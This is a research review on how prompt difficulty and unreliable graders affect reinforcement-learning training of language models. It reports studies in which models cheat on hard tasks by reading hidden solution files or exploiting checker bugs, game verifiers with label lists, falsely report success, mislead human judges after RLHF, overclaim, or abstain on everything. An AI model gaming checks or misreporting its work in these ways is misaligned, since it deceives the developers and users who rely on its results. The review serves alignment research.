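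All these experiments used exact checkers. If a grader wrongly accepts one response out of 16 and rejects the rest, that response gets an advantage of 3.9 under GRPO and 15 under Linear-R. Budianu and Bejar warn about this risk.

### Aiming a filter at harder prompts

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested the value of harder prompts by changing only the target pass rate of a prompt filter. The filter predicts the pass rate on a prompt from the policy's internal activations, before the policy writes any response. At each step the filter scores 24 maths problems, and training uses the six whose predicted pass rates are nearest the target, plus two random ones. Every run had the same limit on generated tokens.

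With a target of 0.5, the filter scored 1.7 points higher than plain GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points higher on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Lowering the target from 0.5 to 0.25 reduced accuracy by 2.8 points on Qwen3-0.6B (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6) and by 1.0 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.4 to 1.6), which removed the gain on both models. Each comparison used 24 random seeds. All the problems had numeric answers, so unreliable labels are unlikely to have caused the drop.

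The filter's other results also favour moderately difficult prompts. In five settings, the average candidate had a predicted pass rate below 0.5, so aiming at 0.5 made the training prompts easier. The filter helped significantly in four of these. It did not help in the seven settings where it made the prompts harder or barely changed their difficulty.

These results conflict with part of Pikus and colleagues' explanation. At the standard learning rate, the filter raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some settings. More mixed groups therefore do not guarantee a better policy.

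The two recommendations are easier to reconcile, because in both cases the useful prompts were those that the policy solved some of the time. The larger models trained on GSM8K quickly mastered all but the hardest problems, so those gave the most mixed groups. The small models trained on MATH still failed most of their candidates, and a target of 0.25 made them fail even more often.

In these runs, the difficulty filter also affected how fast the policy learned more than how well it eventually performed. When Singh and colleagues doubled the training budget for Qwen3-0.6B, the filter's lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5, which is within the margin of error. Doubling the learning rate without any filter worked equally well.

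### How far easy training data carries

Earlier work suggested that hard examples might be unnecessary. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared models that learned from easy or hard questions and tested both on hard ones. They measured

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

where each term is accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, on hard questions or not at all. If accuracy is 50% without training, 58% with easy questions and 60% with hard ones, the share recovered is 80%. For Llama-2-70B, the share was usually between 70% and 100% on science, general knowledge and maths questions.

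Reliable labels sometimes mattered more than difficulty. In science and maths, models trained on high-school questions with 10% wrong labels did better on college questions than models trained on college questions with 20% wrong labels. Developers face a similar choice between easy prompts with an exact checker and hard prompts with an unreliable grader.

But these models learned from only about ten examples in the prompt or 160 in training. Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples drew out knowledge the model already had, and they do not claim that it learned new skills. The benefit also shrank as the examples got easier relative to the test questions. Eighth-grade science questions recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, and third-grade questions recovered 57%.

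*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found weaker transfer. The researchers used the results of thousands of language models to estimate how difficult each question in six benchmarks is for language models. They split each benchmark into ten difficulty levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and sometimes made the model worse on distant ones.

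Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly correlated only weakly with difficulty for models. A dataset that is easy for people may therefore contain problems that are hard for a model, which could explain some of the apparent transfer from easy to hard. This cannot explain all of the transfer, because Hase and colleagues also found strong transfer with a model-based measure of difficulty.

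Neither study used reinforcement learning, which may transfer better from easy problems to hard ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy instances of a task improved results on harder ones with nearly every method tested, and that GRPO generalized best. Sun and colleagues' policy also improved on hard maths problems without any labels for them. In both cases, though, solving the hard problems mostly took longer versions of the procedures used on the easy ones.

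### Preference pairs that are too difficult

The case for dropping difficult examples is strongest for preference data, where the labels are also least reliable. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. To measure difficulty, they trained models on half of the pairs and calculated the loss on the other half. A high loss means that training on other pairs did not help the model recognize the preferred response.

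Selective DPO trains on the easier preference pairs and drops the rest. Keeping the easier half of UltraFeedback, a large dataset of such pairs, raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. Larger models tolerated harder pairs. On a smaller dataset, the best share of the data to keep was 64% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion.

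Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity and are not simply mislabelled. In one test, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, which did not help. But reversing every label helps only if most are wrong. If 30% are wrong, reversing them all makes 70% wrong, and random labels stay random.

A more selective correction, which reversed only the labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores, raised Mistral's win rate by just 0.6 points. This is better evidence, although the reward model may be unreliable on difficult pairs. The effect of model size also supports the capacity explanation, unless larger models just tolerate more noise.

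Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, reply that difficult pairs are useful with a different training objective. They call a pair difficult if language models rated its two responses less than 0.5 points apart, which was true of 7,387 of the roughly 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback. Their method, MixDPO, first trains the policy on the other pairs with ordinary DPO. It then uses the difficult pairs to train the policy to imitate the preferred response, without comparing it to the other one. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

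| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 16.8% | 9.4% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 30.4% | 8.9% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 36.7% | 14.4% | 16.6% |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 but worst on Arena-Hard. Selective DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO disappeared after adjusting for length, which suggests the advantage came partly from longer responses.

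Imitation probably works because it does not depend on the doubtful comparison. If two responses are rated 8.5 and 8.2, their order may be little better than a guess, but both are probably worth imitating. The benefit was limited to the closest pairs. When Pang and colleagues switched about half of the pairs to imitation, the length-adjusted win rate fell to 3.8%, well below ordinary DPO's.

Both papers tested variants of DPO on fixed pairs, so their results may not hold for GRPO. But they show that a developer can discard an unreliable comparison and keep the prompt.

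### Prompts that the policy never solves

GRPO has nothing to reinforce on a prompt the policy never solves, even with a perfect checker. Prompts the policy solves very rarely are hardly better. If the policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training visits that problem 20 times with groups of eight, the chance of sampling even one correct response is only 1.6%.

Dropping such a prompt costs nothing for the time being and saves the computation for eight responses per visit. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run on a task far beyond the model, in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for all 156 steps. (With a learned reward or points for format, such prompts would still change the policy.)

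A prompt that the policy never solves can become useful once the policy has improved on other prompts. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model to find paths through graphs, starting with instances that it never solved. Methods that rewarded partial progress or encouraged varied responses did not help. Adding easier instances did, and the model then solved the hard ones with the same training algorithm. A filter that permanently removed the hard instances at the start would have excluded them even after they became learnable.

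According to *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026), hard prompts often go unsolved for many training steps and then abruptly become solvable. A checker's rewards can't be used to predict this change, because they are all zero until the first success.

*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) found that most problems that were unsolvable at the start gave no useful signal at any point in training. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked 64,000 prompts and found that the policy never produced a correct response to many of them, especially when the policy was weak.

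### Hints and partial solutions

A developer can also help the policy on these prompts. Suppose the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, so only 0.8% of groups of eight responses contain a correct one. If the prompt includes the first third of a solution, the policy might succeed 30% of the time. Then 94% of groups would contain both correct and incorrect responses, and GRPO could learn from them.

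*POPE* (2026) does this with the opening parts of solutions written by people or taken from another trusted source. It uses these solutions only to guide the policy's attempts and never trains the policy to reproduce them. *Self-Hinting Language Models* also adds hints during training and leaves the reward unchanged, so the hints affect only which responses the policy is likely to write. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* uses guidance from a teacher, while *LatentRevise* (2026) tries to recover a training signal from the failed responses.

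The policy will not have the hint after training, so what it learns must carry over to the original prompt. It could get better at completing partial solutions without getting better at starting its own. Measuring the pass rate on the same problems without hints would show whether this had happened.

Hints do not fix an unreliable grader, and they can make its errors more harmful. Suppose the written solution used as a hint and the reference answer are wrong in the same way. Without the hint, the policy may never give that answer, so the wrong label stays what Yang and colleagues call inactive. With the hint, the policy may reach the wrong answer and earn a reward for it, which makes the label active. A developer should therefore check solutions before using them as hints.

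### How to measure what a filter costs

Leaving out hard prompts can reduce capability in three ways. A filter may drop prompts that the policy could already learn from, it may fail to readmit prompts that become learnable later, or it may remove the only prompts that teach some skill. The experiments described so far do not separate these losses, but separate experiments could test for each one.

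To measure the loss from prompts dropped by mistake, a developer could run the filter on problems with verified answers, using the unreliable grader to score eight responses per prompt. The developer would then sample 128 responses to each dropped prompt and score them with an exact checker. Prompts that the policy solves, say, 2 to 20% of the time would count as dropped by mistake. Finally, the developer would compare a policy trained on the kept prompts with one trained on the kept prompts plus those dropped by mistake.

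Both policies would use the exact checker for their rewards and generate the same number of tokens. The difference in their accuracy on new hard problems would then come from the filter's selection of prompts, not from reward errors during training. Measuring that difference would take many random seeds, since Singh and colleagues found differences of only one to three points with 24 seeds.

To measure the capability lost by permanently dropping unsolved prompts, a developer would need to train three policies that start with the same data. The first would use a filter that drops unsolved prompts permanently, the second would use one that retests them every 200 steps, and the third would have no filter. At each checkpoint, the developer would measure all three policies' pass rates on the prompts that the permanent filter had dropped. If the second policy does better than the first, the gap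 is the loss from never readmitting prompts. If the second also matches the third, regular retesting is enough to prevent that loss.

Retesting dropped prompts takes fairly little compute. Testing 1,000 of them with 16 responses each takes 16,000 responses, about as many as 16 training steps with 128 prompts and eight responses per prompt. Doing this every 200 steps increases sampling by about 8%. If the grader is unreliable, the developer would also need to check the accepted responses, because a false positive could readmit a prompt that the policy still cannot solve.

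The loss of a skill is harder to detect because hard problems usually differ from easy ones in several ways at once. A developer could test for this by generating artificial maths problems in which some of the long problems, but none of the short ones, need a particular technique. One policy would train only on the short problems, and a second would train on both the short and long ones. A third would train only on short problems, with some added that need the technique.

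The test would include new short problems that need the technique and new long problems that do not. If the first policy fails only on the problems that need the technique, it lacks the technique rather than the ability to handle long problems. If the third policy does as well as the second on the problems that need the technique, a policy can learn it without hard prompts. The developer could then write easier problems that teach the technique and have answers a program can check.

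## What alignment is lost without the hardest prompts

Easier problems can replace hard ones for teaching a technique, but it is less clear that they can for teaching good conduct, such as honest reporting, following instructions and avoiding shortcuts. If a developer drops the prompts that nobody can grade well, the policy's conduct on them depends on how training on gradable prompts generalizes, but if the developer keeps them, the policy may learn to satisfy a mistaken grader.

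*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this dilemma for tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a new AI model is safe. Human approval does not indicate correctness on these tasks, so the paper gives developers two options. They can train on easier tasks and rely on generalization, or improve the reward, for example by splitting the task into parts that people can check.

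### Rewards on only some of the episodes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an early version of the problem, called *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes, but its performance on all of them counts. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot whose owner rarely has time to inspect its work in detail.

The simplest approach is to ignore the episodes without a reward and train on the rest. According to the paper, this is likely to be very slow. A developer can also train a model to predict the missing rewards, giving less weight to uncertain predictions, or let the agent request the rewards it would learn most from. CARE, which purchases true answers, is a recent example of the last approach.

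If the owner inspects on random days, ignoring the other days does little harm beyond slowing training, because a robot that hides dirt under the rug will eventually lose reward for it. But on the hardest prompts, the reward is missing because they are hard, not by chance. If the owner never looks under the rug, a robot that cleans everywhere earns the same reward as one that cleans only the visible floor, and more training will not favour the first.

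### Shortcuts become more common on harder tasks

Several experiments suggest that keeping hard prompts is risky. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave five models text games and access to a simulated file system that contained a hidden solution file and source code with an exploitable bug. The software recorded any use of either, so no judge had to decide whether a model had cheated.

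In Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, most of the models cheated more as the games got harder. Explicitly banning cheating reduced it but did not end it. Each cheating rate comes from only ten games, so its standard error can be as high as 16 percentage points. The experiment tested models that had already been trained, so it does not show what further training on hard prompts would do.

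Such training could strengthen the tendency even if the policy tried shortcuts equally often at every difficulty. If the policy uses a shortcut that always passes in 2% of its responses to a prompt and solves the prompt properly in 1%, two thirds of the accepted responses use the shortcut.

On an impossible task, every accepted response is a cheat. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

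In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a shortcut that needs no access to files. The model sees descriptions of several trains, some labelled eastbound, and must find the rule for which trains are eastbound, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tests only whether the answer labels these trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To catch this, the team renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again, since a list of names stops working after the renaming but a real rule does not.

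The table gives the results for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, on 250 tasks at each level.

| Difficulty | Real rule | List of labels | Accepted by the original checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Easy | 74% | 15% | 89% |
| Medium | 12% | 59% | 71% |
| Hard | 3% | 74% | 77% |

With the original checker, the hard tasks look easier than the medium ones. A filter that keeps tasks with pass rates between 20% and 80% would keep both levels, although most of the accepted answers are lists.

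GPT-5 Nano was an extreme case, producing about three quarters of all the shortcuts in the study, while the full GPT-5 took only four in 1,000 tasks. GPT-5 Mini took none at its lowest reasoning effort and more than 80 at its highest, so more computation can mean more shortcuts.

Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that differed only in the checker. With the original checker, the rewards before and after renaming began to diverge around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale by step 500. No gap appeared when the checker renamed the objects, so the hard prompts were safe to keep with that checker.

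Even a checker that never accepts a wrong answer can reward bad conduct. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for right answers that models had reached by guessing, searching or recalling instead of by a valid derivation. These shortcuts rose from 2.2% on common maths problems to 28.3% on Olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

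Some of the shortcuts are debatable. One problem asked for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root and tested nearby primes until the product matched. The match proves the answer, because a number has only one prime factorization, but Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut. Their automatic judge also missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts identified.

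### When people are the grader

For tasks without a checker, the reward usually comes from human approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested what models learn from such a reward. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

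With a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences, the judges' approval of the answers rose by 9.4 points while accuracy barely changed. The judges accepted 46.7% of the model's wrong answers before its training and 70.2% afterwards. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points, again with almost no gain in correctness. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test the judges wrote, and its code was harder to read.

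Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward model had never seen the stories, so it could only score how convincing an argument sounded. The policy had seen only the beginnings, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question, so it could rarely learn to answer correctly.

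When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer policy that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer policy but the original restrictions, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues defend the restrictions as realistic because people often judge answers without reading everything.

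We can still learn about prompts that nobody can grade well from the original experiment, because it came close to creating them by accident. Approval rose without any improvement in accuracy, and the remedy was to give the grader and the policy the missing information.

Other evidence also supports the broader concern. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80%, but it also increased misleading language, including unverified claims and true statements that give a false impression. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

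### What carries over from gradable prompts

Dropping the ungradable prompts is safe only if a policy trained on the rest also behaves well on the dropped ones. A direct test would be to train a policy on prompts with reliable rewards, then measure honesty, instruction following and use of shortcuts on prompts that the training grader could not score, but such tests are hard to find. The studies of transfer from easy to hard problems measured accuracy, and a policy can solve a problem and still misreport its work.

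The closest evidence comes from *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), in which a policy reads a Python function and decides whether it is buggy or correct. If the policy answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. The policy cannot prove "correct" in the same way. A "correct" answer receives a fixed reward b without any check, and a valid failing input receives r.

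Suppose the policy finds a valid input with probability p when it tries, and a valid input earns a reward of r. On a buggy function, trying earns p × r on average, while wrongly answering "correct" always earns b. Honesty should therefore earn more reward when p × r / b is above 1. The table shows how a 3-billion-parameter code model behaved on new functions.

| Functions in training | p × r / b | Buggy ones called buggy | Correct ones called correct |
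|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 66% | 80% |
| Buggy and correct | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| Buggy and correct | 2 | 74% | 79% |
| Buggy and correct | 3 | 93% | 45% |
| Buggy only | 1.25 | 100% | 0% |

In the second row, training on an unchecked reward that was slightly too generous made the policy stop reporting bugs altogether. In similar runs on logic problems, the policy's internal activations still distinguished most of the cases it misreported, so the training had damaged its honesty more than its knowledge.

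The last row shows a harm from dropping prompts. In this case, the training set left out the correct functions, for which the right answer has no proof that the checker can confirm. Within 30 steps, the policy called every correct function buggy. It had carried over to the missing prompts a habit of answering "buggy" rather than a tendency to answer truthfully.

Each row after the first is a single run, and the last run was shorter than the others. The task also makes this kind of transfer unusually easy, because both kinds of function share the same two answers. Bottman and Oblomkov found that a training update on one kind changed the preference for "buggy" almost equally on both. Broader habits of honesty may transfer less, or in a more useful way.

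The order of training also mattered. On harder logic problems with a ratio of 0.92, the policy's honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47%. When the policy first trained with rewards only for valid proofs, it stayed at least 67% honest at the same payoffs, because its higher success rate had made honest attempts worth more than bluffing.

Finished models also differ widely in honesty on work that is hard to check. *K-Bench* (2026) gave models real scientific requests and found overclaiming in 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 overclaimed in 32.6% and an OpenAI model of nearly equal overall quality in 9.7%. Capability alone does not seem to make a model honest, but we cannot tell from these figures which training choices made the difference.

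In theory, a developer could measure how well conduct generalizes by holding out entire requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, define a requirement as a way of scoring behaviour, a set of situations and a limit on the acceptable loss. They compare how badly the policy violates its training requirements with how badly it violates new ones:

gap = average squared violation on all requirements − average squared violation on training requirements

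When losses are between 0 and 1, their simplest method uses 3,506 newly sampled requirements and about 70,000 scored examples to estimate this gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

The guarantee covers only the population of requirements the developer samples from, and someone has to score the policy on each new requirement. If the developer can sample only requirements that can be graded, the guarantee covers only those. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when a policy will generalize to requirements it has not seen.

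### Paying the policy to say "I don't know"

A third option is to have the policy abstain instead of the grader, by rewarding it for admitting that it does not know.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If an answer is right with probability p, it earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. Answering therefore stops paying when

λ > p / (1 − p)

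They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, where 70.1% of its answers were right, so the threshold was 0.701 / 0.299 = 2.34. (They did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, which would move the threshold.)

With penalties below the threshold, the policy abstained on only 1 to 3% of new problems. At four times the threshold, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Answering at that penalty requires 90% accuracy, and the policy reached at most 80% before it stopped answering.

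At 1.25 times the threshold, the policy still answered 94% of the problems, because its accuracy rose quickly enough to make answering worthwhile. It was somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times in eight and on 1% of the others.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on multiple-choice medical questions. The reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.3 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only above 65% accuracy. Granite-3.3-2B, which was right on 47% of questions, learned to abstain on all of them.

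Qwen3-4B, which started at 67.5%, abstained on 41% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 27.3% to 10.3%, and its right answers from 65.4% to 48.0%. It lost about as many right answers as wrong ones, though the test had only about 100 questions.

On open-ended maths problems, reinforcement learning alone did not teach Granite to abstain, because the model almost never wrote "I don't know" and so almost never earned the reward for doing so. When Jha and colleagues trained it on examples of abstention before reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the problems, but its accuracy fell from 46% to 35%.

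Instructions can cause a similar loss. Ren and colleagues told models to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if they had no valid derivation. On hard maths problems, right answers reached by shortcuts fell from 9.4% of all responses to 2.1%, but right answers with an acceptable derivation also fell, from 41.2% to 35.2%.

This trade-off is worst on hard prompts. If the policy is right 10% of the time, any penalty above 0.11 makes "I don't know" the better choice. Once the policy stops answering, it no longer produces the rare correct responses that the reward could reinforce.

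The reward also needs reliable labels to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With an imperfect grader, the policy learns to answer when the observed pass rate, not the true one, is high enough. If the grader accepts 80% of all answers regardless of correctness, answering has a positive expected reward at any penalty below 4, even if the policy is always wrong. If the grader accepts answers at random half the time, the expected reward for answering is always positive when the penalty is below 1 and always negative when it is above 1. Neither grader's verdicts depend on whether the answer is right, so they can't train the policy to recognize what it knows.

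Rewarding "I don't know" on every ungradable prompt would teach the policy to withhold any answers it knows but the grader cannot check. The remaining option is to teach abstention on gradable prompts and hope that it carries over to ungradable ones, which requires the same kind of generalization as dropping the ungradable prompts.

### Is a bad reward worse than none?

The case for dropping these prompts is that harm from a bad reward is hard to see and may be hard to reverse. Bowkis and colleagues point out that optimizing for human approval shifts errors toward those that reviewers are least likely to catch. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, the worst collapses looked permanent because the policy no longer produced honest responses for a reward to reinforce. A developer who leaves a prompt out can add it once a better grader exists.

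The argument against dropping ungradable prompts is that they cover much of the work people will want advanced models to do. Bowkis and colleagues focus on AI systems that do safety research. These systems must judge whether tests on one model are evidence about another, and how much confidence to place in many results that share the same assumptions. Developers cannot safely find the systems' mistakes by releasing a dangerous model and watching what happens. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must train models to do this work reliably, though neither generalization nor better oversight is yet a proven way to do so.

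The two sides disagree largely about how well conduct carries over from easier prompts to the hardest ones, and neither needs to defend raw human approval as a reward. A developer could measure this using problems whose answers are known but hidden from the training grader. One policy would train without these problems, a second would train on them with the unreliable grader, and a third would train on them with the true answers.

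The developer would then use the hidden answers to count shortcuts and false claims of success on new problems of the same kind. Comparing the first and third policies would measure the alignment lost by dropping the problems, and comparing the first and second would show whether the bad reward was worse than none. The result might not apply to problems whose answers nobody knows, since the test requires known answers.
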